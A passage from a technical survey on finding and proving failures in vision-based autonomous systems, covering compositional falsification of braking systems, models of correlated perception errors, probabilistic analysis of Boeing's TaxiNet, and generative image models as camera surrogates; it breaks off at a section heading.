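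The same formula shows why one number per image is enough for the taxiing controller. The pixels affect the aircraft only through the rudder command, so $B_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}$ is the gradient of the network with respect to the pixels, multiplied by a single number. The gradient gives the noise pattern, and the sign of the number determines whether the aircraft should turn left or right at that step.

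Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on a simulated steam condenser with a recurrent network as its controller. The adversary could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 of 35 seconds. Each search had 60 seconds of computing time:

| Search | Runs with a failure | Average number of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
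| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a dead end. Gradient steps alone, started from three different constant steam flows, reduced the margin from about 0.2 to about 0.0003 and then stalled just short of a failure. The combined searches found violations, but only slight ones, with an average margin of around −0.002. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises the case studies for omitting comparisons with several other black-box and white-box methods. The result is strong evidence that gradients help on this one system, where the disturbance is a single smooth signal.

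This method is hard to apply to the taxiing test for two reasons. First, it requires smooth activation functions, but the taxiing network uses rectified linear units. Yaghoubi and Fainekos expect that an extension could handle these. Second, the matrix $A_t$ includes the effect of a small movement of the aircraft on every pixel of the camera image, and an ordinary flight simulator does not provide that derivative. A tester could estimate the derivative by rendering a few extra images at each step, because the aircraft's state consists of only a few numbers.

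*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) uses a differentiable renderer. Gradient searches, like other optimisers, typically return a single failure, so *RADIUM* uses the gradients to sample many, as does *Model-Based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*. In *RADIUM*'s experiments, the version with gradients converged in as little as half the iterations of the version without. The disturbance in *RADIUM* is a fixed set of environment parameters, and every run lasts the same number of steps, so the likelihoods of its failures are directly comparable.

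## When does a perception error become a failure of the whole system?

The taxiing search selected image noise by its effect on the aircraft's path. A tester can also start with the perception network's errors, which are usually easy to find, but must then work out which ones matter to the whole system. Counting the errors is not enough to determine this. In a robot navigation experiment from *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a change to the planner's settings raised the rate of missed obstacles from 54% to 64%, while the collision rate fell from 14% to 2%. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates from highway data that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can become failures of the vehicle, because the others happen in traffic situations that are not dangerous. The estimate assumes that misses are equally common at all speeds.

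### A braking example

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, can brake at 8 m/s², and must stop at least 5 m short. It has to begin braking at a distance of at least

$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 8} + 5$$

At 20 m/s this is 25 + 5 = 30 m. If the run starts at 25 m, immediate full braking stops the car only when it reaches the obstacle, so the run fails even with perfect perception. If the run starts at 60 m and the network misses the obstacle in the first image, the network still has 1.5 s to detect it. With 20 images a second and brakes that stay on after the first detection, the run fails only if the network misses the obstacle in all 31 images from 60 m down to 30 m.

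Now add a radar that applies the brakes at 30 m, whatever the camera network reports. Simulating each start twice, once with a network that is always right and once with one that is always wrong, shows where the camera matters:

| Start | Network always right | Network always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 25 m away | fails | fails |
| 20 m/s, 60 m away | safe | safe |
| 25 m/s, 60 m away | safe | fails |

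At 25 m/s the car has to begin braking at 44 m, so the radar acts too late. Of the three starting conditions, only this one lies in the region of uncertainty, the set of conditions where the system is safe with perfect perception but unsafe with wrong perception. Looking for misclassified images in the other two cases wastes effort, because misclassification there does not change whether the system is safe.

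### Signal temporal logic

To automate this comparison, we must write the requirement in a form that a program can evaluate. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities such as $d \ge 5$, which we can combine using "and", "not" and time operators. The operator $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "at some point", each within a stated interval. The braking requirement is $G_{[0,T]}(d \ge 5)$.

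Every STL formula also has a margin of satisfaction, like the one that falsification minimises. For $d \ge 5$ the margin is $d - 5$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the smallest value over time, and "at some point" takes the largest. The margin of the braking requirement is therefore

$$\rho = \min_{0\le t\le T}\,\bigl(d(t)-5\bigr)$$

A car that stops 8 m short has a margin of 3, and one that stops 2 m short has a margin of −3. The same rules cover more complicated requirements, such as braking fully within half a second whenever the obstacle is closer than 30 m. The margin for this requirement compares metres with metres per second squared, so its size depends on the units, although its sign does not.

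### Compositional falsification

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, turn the comparison into a search. It is compositional because one program analyses the vehicle and another analyses the network:

1. Replace the network with one that is always right. Simulate the system over the range of starting conditions and record the set $U^+$ in which the requirement holds.
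2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong, which gives the set $U^-$.
3. Subtract to obtain the region of uncertainty, $U^+ \setminus U^-$.
4. Generate images only for conditions in this region, and find images that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system with the real network on those images. A negative margin means that the error causes a failure. Otherwise the error is harmless in that run, and the search continues.

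The first two steps need no images because the network's output is fixed in advance. In the braking system, only the starting speed and distance are left to vary. Starting conditions that lead to failure even with perfect perception also count as system failures, but no improvement to the network would remove them.

The fourth step still involves a huge number of images, since a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible versions. Instead of searching them all, Dreossi and colleagues place a car on a photograph of a desert road and vary three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. They choose the combinations with low-discrepancy sequences, which fill a space more evenly than random points. The Halton sequence in base 2, for example, begins ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛, ⅝, so each new point falls in a gap left by the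 earlier ones. The program then interpolates between the sampled points to predict, from the three numbers alone, whether the network will recognise the car.

### Experiments with two braking systems

Dreossi and colleagues used 1,000 sampled pictures to analyse AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. On 300 further random pictures, the interpolated prediction disagreed with AlexNet 8.67% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.33% of the time. These figures measure the error of the approximation, not of the classifiers. Inception-v3 was harder to approximate but recognised more of the cars than AlexNet, which had most trouble with cars in the middle of the road rather than in a lane.

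They then connected AlexNet to an emergency braking system modelled in Simulink, a simulation program for engineers. A radar covers the last 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on the classifier, and a detection puts it into a warning mode. The starting speed ranged up to 40 mph and the distance up to 60 m. The requirement was that the distance stay above zero, so the margin is simply the smallest distance in metres. These are the published runs from the region of uncertainty:

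| Start | AlexNet's answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | missed | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | missed | −23.86 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | missed | −24.38 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | missed | 7.40 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | missed | 7.67 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | missed | 9.93 |
| 27 mph, 45 m, car moved to the side | detected | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m, car moved to the side | detected | 12.41 |

Failing to detect a car 45 m away caused a collision at 27 mph but not at 25 mph. The margin drops by more than 30 m between these speeds, probably because the controller switches between separate braking modes. An optimiser that relies on the margin shrinking gradually would have little indication that such a drop was near, which is one reason to narrow the search beforehand.

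The controller may also contribute to the collisions. At 27 mph, or 12 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 9 m, so a radar with a range of 30 m should be enough. The simulated car evidently brakes later or more weakly when it has had no warning. Correcting that might help more than retraining the classifier.

The sampling also found an isolated error by Inception-v3 among many correct answers, for a car 4.88 m away. This seemingly dangerous error does not change the outcome, because the braking system does not use the classifier at that distance. A collision occurs from there at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whether or not the classifier is right.

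These results demonstrate the method on a few selected cases. Dreossi and colleagues do not compare how much computation it needs with how much a search over all starting conditions and pictures would need. Each counterexample also specifies only one picture, for the starting distance, although the view changes as the car approaches.

Their second experiment used Udacity's driving simulator and a small network that detected cows on the road. They trained and validated the network on 1,000 images, and it reached 95% accuracy on the validation images. Varying the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the picture revealed a cluster of misclassified images and an isolated one. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision. This experiment went straight from misclassified images to full simulation without using the two extreme versions of the network,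 much as the VerifAI toolkit later did for Boeing's taxiing system.

Without a full simulation, such errors are only candidates for system failures. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, used 1,000 synthetic pictures to find blind spots in two object detectors. SqueezeDet had trouble with cars toward the right of the middle of the road, and Yolo with cars on the far left. Whether either blind spot could cause a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle.

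### Limits of the two extremes

A yes-or-no classifier has exactly one wrong answer for each image, but a network that estimates a position has infinitely many, so "always wrong" is not well defined for it. If the taxiing network always reports a position 3 m too far to the right, the steering law of Katz and colleagues brings the aircraft to rest 3 m to the left of the centreline, well inside the 10 m limit. If the error may have any size and direction, the aircraft can leave the runway from every start. The subtraction then removes nothing, so the region of uncertainty contains every start that is safe with perfect perception.

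For continuous estimates, finding how large an error the system can tolerate is more useful. A car at 20 m/s that brakes when the estimated distance falls to 40 m can tolerate an overestimate of 10 m, while an underestimate only makes it brake early. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on "perception contracts", in which researchers look for a bound on the estimation error that is tight enough to prove the closed loop safe.

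Even for a classifier, constant error may not be the worst case. A car might approach a traffic island that it can pass on either side, with the network's output deciding which. The car passes safely on the left if the network is always right and on the right if it is always wrong, but it hits the island if the output changes halfway. The subtraction would leave this starting condition out of the region of uncertainty, so the search would never examine it. The problem can't arise in a braking system where an extra detection never does harm. It matters more for proofs than for tests. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their framework could also verify a system, but such a proof would have to show that a mixture of right and wrong outputs is never worse than constant error.

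### Errors that build up over time

In most automated vehicles, a tracker combines detections from successive images, so it can compensate for a few missed detections but can also make an error last longer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses then lead to a crash.

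In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) searched for errors that build up in a system based on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A neural network detects vehicles in each scan, a Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy measurements) tracks them, and a second network predicts where they will go. The researchers used adaptive stress testing with a tree of random seeds, as in the tests of ACAS X.

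In the first experiment, the disturbance removed lidar points from one turning vehicle. If each of $m$ points disappears independently with probability $\theta = 0.1$, the likelihood of losing a particular set of $n$ points is

$$\theta^{\,n}(1-\theta)^{m-n}$$

Under this model, each lost point makes the disturbance nine times less likely. The search found a failure caused by removing only 15 points, all from one scan. The detector reported the vehicle's heading as almost reversed, and the system predicted that it would drive the opposite way. An attack that treats each scan separately removed 112 points and hid the vehicle completely. Removing those 97 additional points makes the attack about $10^{92}$ times less likely than the 15-point disturbance over the same scans.

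The second experiment added simulated rain to 123 recorded driving scenes, each 20 s long. A failure meant losing a track, placing a tracked object more than 2 m off, or predicting a final position more than 15 m off. In heavy rain, the search found a failure in 51.2% of the scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The scan-by-scan attack produced a failure in 69.1% of the scenes, but it removed 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle, while the heavy-rain search changed only about 0.04% of them. Over the whole scan, rain disturbed 4.1% of all points and the attack 0.11%.

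All of these failures occurred in tracking, before a wrong prediction could develop. When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction failures, the search found them in 29.3% of the scenes, random sampling found them in 21.9%, and the scan-by-scan attack found none. Attacking each scan as hard as possible prevents the system from forming a track, which it needs to make a prediction.

The study replays recorded data, so a wrong estimate cannot change how the car moves. In one scene, rain made a vehicle in the next lane appear to turn into the car's path. A real car might have braked hard, which could be dangerous in traffic, or the next few scans might have corrected the estimate in time. The failures are errors in the system's estimates of its surroundings, and determining which would cause a crash would require a closed-loop simulation.

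### Runs of missed images

In the braking example without radar, a failure from 60 m requires 31 misses in a row. Suppose that the network misses the obstacle in 10% of images on average. The probability of failure then depends almost entirely on how the misses are grouped:

| Pattern of misses | Probability of missing all 31 images |
|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | $10^{-31}$ |
| In bursts of 0.1 s on average | $9\times10^{-11}$ |
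| In bursts of 1 s on average | 2% |
| All or none of the images in a run | 10% |

The middle rows use a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which the next state depends only on the current one. The last row could describe an obstacle whose colour the network never recognises. A test on shuffled images would give the same 10% error rate in all four cases.

One way to allow for correlation over time is to keep the independent model but use a lower detection probability, as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does. The adjustment can be large. To reproduce the 2% in the table, an independent model would need a miss rate of 88% per image instead of 10%.

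Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested such patterns of missed detections in closed loop. They replaced the perception of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a two-state chain and had the simulated car follow another vehicle to a red light. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, and the length of the longest gap between detections mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

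The opposite held when a pedestrian crossed the road. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the probability of this approached one half, the system could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this failure with the fatal crash of a test vehicle in March 2018. In another of their scenarios, a pedestrian stood in the road and the car failed even with little or no perception error, so the fault lay in its decision-making.

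The controller also determines which errors matter. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency braking system that releases the brakes whenever the detector misses the obstacle. If a car of this kind misses the obstacle in every other image, its average deceleration falls from 8 to 4 m/s², and at 20 m/s it has to begin braking at 55 m instead of 30 m, so scattered misses are dangerous too. If the brakes instead stay on after the first detection, scattered misses become harmless, but every false alarm brings the car to a full stop.

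### Measured error rates in place of the network

If a tester knows how often each perception error occurs in each state, a program can calculate the probability of failure without any images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for Boeing's TaxiNet. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then used 11,108 labelled images to count how often the network put each true class into each estimated class. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. With $C(s,\hat s)$ for the number of images with true state $s$ and estimate $\hat s$, the probability of an estimate is

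$$\alpha(s,\hat s) = \frac{C(s,\hat s)}{\sum_{s'} C(s,s')}$$

These probabilities replace both the camera and the network, so the size of the network doesn't affect the analysis. Together with simple models of the steering and the aircraft, they form a Markov chain, and the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the chain reaches a failure.

In the published results, two unnecessary turns in a row can cause a failure. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network reports a leftward heading in 30.4% of images. Mainly for this reason, an aircraft on the centreline turns right unnecessarily with a probability of 26.6%. It is then to the right of the centreline and heading right. The probability that the network's next estimate makes it turn right again is only 3.7%, but a second right turn takes it past the 35° heading limit. The probability of failing this way in the first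 two decisions is therefore about 1% (26.6% × 3.7%). The coarse classes contribute to that figure because a single turn moves the aircraft from the middle heading class to the outermost one.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image and takes another when the activity inside the network matches patterns linked to large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. Heading accuracy on those images was 76%, up from 70%, and the calculated failure probabilities fell. They also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but could not get beyond four time steps within two hours. Cleaveland and colleagues instead gave each detection probability a range, widened to cover changes within each distance class, and calculated bounds on the probability of a collision. Their bounds contained the rate observed in CARLA, where 330 of 500 runs ended in a crash.

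The product of 26.6% and 3.7% is valid only if the two errors are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the assumption openly: the images are independent samples from a distribution that stays the same. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested its effect by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They calculated the probability of failure over 40 time steps, taking the worst case among starts that are on the centreline and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%:

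| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the earlier method, which pools all the images. Its result is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. Using a separate matrix for each lighting condition corrects this, but only if someone has identified lighting as a cause. Within each condition, the method still treats errors as independent from step to step, so a wet patch that stays in view for several seconds would cause the same problem again. *The missing link*, a 2021 proposal for safety arguments about perception, likewise uses a separate formula for each condition to relate single-frame error rates to sequences of errors.

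Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid probabilities in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They first check that the system is safe with perfect perception, then calculate every sequence of network outputs that keeps it safe. In the taxiing model above, this would exclude any estimate that causes a right turn when the aircraft is already heading right, but allow many other errors. The method is much finer-grained than assuming perception is either perfect or always wrong, and it covers consecutive errors however they are correlated. But it requires a finite set of output classes and doesn't show how likely the network is to produce an excluded sequence.

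Measured error rates can also become outdated when the surroundings change. Peper and colleagues give each transition in their model a range of probabilities, then use runs from a new environment to calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to fall within those ranges. This lets them state, for example, with 95% confidence that the system is safe in at least 90% of runs. They tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill while a network estimates its position from images. The check needs runs in which the true state is known, so someone has to collect labelled data in every new environment.

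None of these probabilistic models contains an image, so if a calculation shows that two wrong headings in a row are dangerous, an engineer still has to find out what the camera images would look like when those errors occur.

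## How can a generative model stand in for the camera?

To find which images cause a failure, a tester needs a description of every image the camera might produce in a given state. The easiest description to write is a limit on how far each pixel may change, but it doesn't match how real images vary. Suppose the sun comes out and every pixel brightens by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit that includes the brighter image must let each pixel rise by 0.2, but it doesn't require the pixels to rise together. It therefore also allows an image in which only a narrow strip brightens, which looks like a painted line on an empty road. The real images lie on a single path from dark to bright, while the images the limit allows fill a box with as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

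The extra images matter because a controller may fail on them. In the taxiing tests of Julian and colleagues, pixel changes of 0.028 were enough to take the aircraft off the runway. A painted dash almost certainly changes the pixels it covers by more than that. If the tester lets every pixel vary enough for a dash to appear or disappear, the set of allowed images also includes the harmful patterns, so the controller can't be proven safe on that set.

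Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose to learn the set from examples. Their generator takes an image and a few latent variables and produces a changed image. The set contains everything it produces while the latent variables stay within a fixed distance of zero. For a controller, the generator $g$ takes the state $s$ in place of the image, and the set of possible images becomes

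$$O(s) = \{\,g(s,z) : z \in Z\,\}$$

where $Z$ is a box that gives each latent variable a lower and an upper limit. $O(s)$ may have a complicated shape, but the tester only has to specify the box. In the taxiing problem, a small range of positions and headings together with two latent variables makes a box in four dimensions. Cai and colleagues describe the generator and controller, joined end to end, as one network of eight fully connected layers. It takes four numbers and returns a steering angle, so the 128 pixels are only an intermediate step.

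Researchers have tried other image models. Cai and colleagues note that geometric camera models, which derive the image from the geometry of the scene, don't apply to complex scenes. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a scene made of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and computes lower and upper bounds on the images from a range of camera positions. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into latent variables (eight here) and reconstructs the images from them. Images with similar features have similar latent values.

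### The taxiing generator

Katz and colleagues built their generator from 10,000 X-Plane images, reduced to the usual 8 by 16 pixels and labelled with crosstrack position and heading error. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposite goals. The generator $g$ produces an image from a state and randomly drawn latent variables. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is real. In the standard form, training solves

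$$\min_g \max_D\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log D(o,s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(g(s,z),s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $o$ is a real image taken in state $s$. The formula rewards images that pass as real but gives the latent variables no particular meaning. Training has to find a use for them, such as choosing between a dash of the centreline and the gap between dashes.

Katz and colleagues' first generator was a DCGAN, a common convolutional design, with two latent variables. Akinwande and colleagues count 2.76 million parameters in it, which makes it hard to analyse with exact tools. Katz and colleagues therefore distilled it into a smaller network with four hidden layers of 256 rectified linear units each, trained to output the same image as the DCGAN for the same state and latent variables. The smaller network has about 232,000 parameters, a twelfth as many.

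They also trained the small network directly against a discriminator, without the DCGAN. This version suffered mode collapse, in which a generator produces almost the same image whatever the latent variables are, though each image can still look realistic. Mode collapse is particularly misleading in safety work because it makes the controller look better. A generator that never shows the gap between dashes leaves out the images on which Julian and colleagues found the network most vulnerable, so a proof over the remaining images is easier.

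Distillation avoided the collapse, but some images near the ends of the latent range contained visible artefacts. Katz and colleagues therefore limited both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. If the latent variables range over ±1 in training, this limit keeps only 64% of the latent space with two variables, and would keep 41% with four. The discarded part may also contain realistic images that the generator can't produce from the rest.

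### Recall

To check whether the generator covers the real images, Katz and colleagues measured its recall. For each real image $o$ taken in state $s$, they looked for the closest image that the generator can produce:

$$r(o,s) = \min_{z\in Z}\ \|g(s,z) - o\|_2$$

A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one of the 128 pixels from white to black. A collapsed generator scores badly because it produces only one image per state, which can't match both a dash and a gap.

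Wong and Kolter state nearly the same requirement as the "necessary subset property", which holds when the learned set contains an image within a chosen distance of a given real image. They prove that a well-trained conditional variational autoencoder has this property, but note that real training may not reach the theoretical limit. In their model of real lighting changes, the best latent variables gave an error of 0.006, while randomly drawn ones averaged 0.049, so recall is a poor measure of how accurate a typical generated image is.

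High recall doesn't guarantee realistic images. A generator that could produce every possible image would have perfect recall, as would a pixel limit wide enough to allow everything. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) therefore pairs recall with precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones. In its tests, restricting the latent variables of a face generator raised precision and lowered recall, which reached zero under the tightest restriction. Limiting the taxiing generator to ±0.8 probably had the same effects on a smaller scale. For a proof, low recall is worse than low precision because the controller may fail on real images that the generator omits. Low precision causes false alarms and makes it harder to prove that a safe controller is safe.

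Distance in pixels also ignores how the controller responds. A change of 0.028 in all 128 pixels has a length of $0.028\sqrt{128} \approx 0.32$, about a third of the length for one pixel turning from white to black. Yet a series of such changes took the aircraft off the runway when a solver chose the pattern. A generator's ordinary errors will rarely form such a harmful pattern, but a small distance doesn't rule it out.

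Recall also can't detect conditions missing from the collection. If none of the 10,000 images shows rain, failing to produce rain doesn't lower a generator's recall. Akinwande and colleagues report that the original DCGAN was trained on all 10,000 images, so its recall on them measures how well it fits its training data, not how well it predicts new images.

### A world model without latent variables

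Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, object to using any latent variables. They argue that GAN training uses them to produce variety, whereas verification needs the exact image for each state. A latent variable without physical meaning also has no natural limits. If the limits are set wide, it can alter background pixels irrelevant to control, and those changes accumulate when a verifier follows the system over many steps.

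Their alternative is a deterministic world model, a function $g(s)$ that gives exactly one image for each state. Unlike the world model in DreamTest, it does not predict how the state changes, because the equations of motion already do that. The network produces a grayscale image of 96 by 96 pixels and, from its published layer sizes, has about 31,000 parameters. Its training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\bigl\|C(g(s)) - C(o)\bigr\|^2$$

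where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared pixel error and $C$ is the controller. Dark pixels count for more in $L_{\text{rec}}$, since the objects that matter were mostly darker than the background. The second term penalises images that make the controller act differently than it would on the real image.

Geng and colleagues compared this model with a GAN that had two latent variables on a braking task and three standard control problems. Image error is the mean squared error on a 0–1 scale, and path error is how far the states drift from those reached with the real images, as a share of each variable's range:

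| System | Image error, GAN | Image error, deterministic | Action error, GAN | Action error, deterministic | Path error, GAN | Path error, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.0273 | 0.0019 | 0.064 | 0.014 | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| Car in a valley | 0.0480 | 0.0029 | 0.311 | 0.018 | 3.52% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 0.0076 | 0.0008 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Braking | 0.0254 | 0.0080 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 5.26% | 4.45% |

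Image error was a poor guide to behaviour. Without the controller term, the model of the car in the valley had a slightly lower image error than with it, 0.0023, but its path error was 3.05%, almost as bad as the GAN's. Adding the term cut the path error to 0.07%. In a separate series, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 made the image error six times larger while the path error stayed at its lowest. The images no longer looked much like the camera's, but they were right in the parts this controller used. Such a model fits one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller must also fit a new model.

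The comparison suits the deterministic design because Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function that gives one image per state. Any variation the GAN adds then counts as an error. On a real runway, where images vary at a fixed state, the deterministic model would face a different problem. Suppose that a certain pixel shows white paint, with a value of 0.9, in 40% of the images taken in one state, and asphalt, with a value of 0.4, in the rest. The single value with the lowest squared error is the average,

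$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

which the camera never records. Minimising the absolute error instead gives 0.4, so the paint disappears. In either case the controller never receives the alternation between dash and gap that caused trouble in the taxiing test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

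Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but choose what they represent. For the colour version of the braking problem, they recorded 13,056 images over 240 simulated drives and drew one sun altitude between 0° and 90° for each drive. The model receives the distance and speed as the state $s$ and the sun's altitude as the latent variable $z$. It learns to reproduce the image recorded under those conditions by ordinary regression, without using a discriminator or the controller. Training takes about half a minute on one processor.

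The state first passes through a series of layers that build up the picture. The latent variable then adjusts the picture at two points near the end. At each point, every channel $h$ (one layer of the picture, such as its red component) becomes

$$(1+\gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant. All the pixels in a channel receive the same scaling and shift, which keeps the shape of the scene tied to the state. The design suits brightness and colour. It seems less suited to variation that moves things within the picture, such as a sliding shadow or the dashes on the centreline.

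Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the earlier generators on images that their own models had not seen in training. The pixel error is the root mean square on a 0–1 scale. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical images:

| System | Image model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | DCGAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
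| Taxiing | Distilled network | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
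| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models did better in every case, partly because of how the models were scored. The colour world model received the sun's true altitude for each image, while the GANs produced a single image per state with their latent variables set to the middle of the range. A score based on the distance to one real image also penalises variety. If the images in some state have a variance of $V$, a model that always outputs their average has a mean squared error of $V$. A perfect generator, which draws images from the true distribution, has an error of $2V$ because its image and the real one vary independently. In the taxiing problem, the distilled network's squared error is only 1.6 times that of the best world model, so this effect alone could account for the gap. However, the distilled network also had an advantage, since the DCGAN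 it copied had trained on the test images.

The braking figures have another weakness. Cai and colleagues did not publish the images they used to train their GANs, and Akinwande and colleagues recorded new ones in a recent version of CARLA. If the lighting or the road differed, some of the GANs' error reflects a change of scene. This weakens the evidence that GANs draw these simple scenes badly, though the table is still good evidence that a very small network can draw them.

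### Claims about real conditions

A proof that uses the taxiing generator can cover every image it produces when both latent variables are between −0.8 and 0.8, but nobody can translate that range into times of day or types of weather. The limits on the braking GAN of Cai and colleagues, which keep each of its four latent variables within ±0.01, are even harder to interpret. If the GAN was trained on values from −1 to 1, these limits would cover a hundred-millionth of the training range by volume and probably allow almost no variation in the images, but if it was trained only on values within ±0.01, they would cover the whole range. Geng and colleagues trained a braking GAN on ±0.05, so such narrow training ranges do occur.

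A proof with a deterministic model covers a range of positions and speeds, but assumes that each state always produces the same image. That assumption may be reasonable for a factory camera under constant lighting, but outdoors it leaves out the image variation most likely to cause the network to make errors.

With sun altitude as the latent variable, the claim can be stated in conditions an operator can check. If the controller is safe only when the sun is at least 20° above the horizon, the operator can forbid its use when the sun is lower. However, this is the only physical latent variable that Akinwande and colleagues name, and only the colour braking model has it. That model still produces a single image for a given state and sun altitude, so it averages over clouds, wet roads and anything else the latent variable does not represent. A GAN can in principle learn such variation from unlabelled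 photographs, whereas physical latent variables require someone to decide in advance which conditions matter and record them with every image.

Every design with latent variables also needs a rule for how those variables change over time. Akinwande and colleagues keep the sun in one place during each training drive, but their analysis lets its altitude change at every step, so it can jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. A proof that allows such jumps also covers every drive with a steady sun, but the analysis could also find failures that would never occur because they depend on the jumps.

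Even a good surrogate's images differ from the camera's. The best taxiing model has a typical error of 0.032 per pixel, slightly more than the 0.028 that proved dangerous in the taxiing test. If testers allowed each generated image a pixel limit wide enough to cover the model's errors, they would bring back the problem the generator was meant to solve.

Statistical methods offer a weaker link to the real system. The first version of Geng and colleagues' work runs the system from the same starting states with real and generated images and records the largest deviation between the two paths. With 99 pairs of runs, the deviation in a new pair has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded, provided the new pair comes from the same distribution. A verifier can then widen its computed paths by that amount. The revised version leaves this step for future work.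 *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* also combines a conditional generative network with statistical bounds that assume no particular distribution. Neither approach extends to weather or lighting that the sampled runs don't represent.

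## How are failures found in a latent space, and do they occur in the real system?

A tester who replaces the camera with a generative model can search for failures by choosing the model's latent variables instead of changing pixels. Katz and colleagues built their taxiing generator for proofs, but they note that the same methods could find failure trajectories. At each step of the closed loop, the search chooses the latent variables $z_t$ from which the generator produces the image. If the latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, the most likely failure solves

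$$\min\ \tfrac12\sum_t \|z_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } s_T\in E$$

Finding failures in a latent space is the sensor-noise problem with latent variables in place of standardised errors, so the same tree searches and trained adversaries can solve it. The search space is much smaller than it would be for pixels. A 20-second taxiing run contains 20 images with a total of 2,560 pixels, but only 40 latent variables.

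If the latent variables are instead uniform over a box, all sequences are equally likely and the search becomes plain falsification.

### Fresh and fixed latent variables

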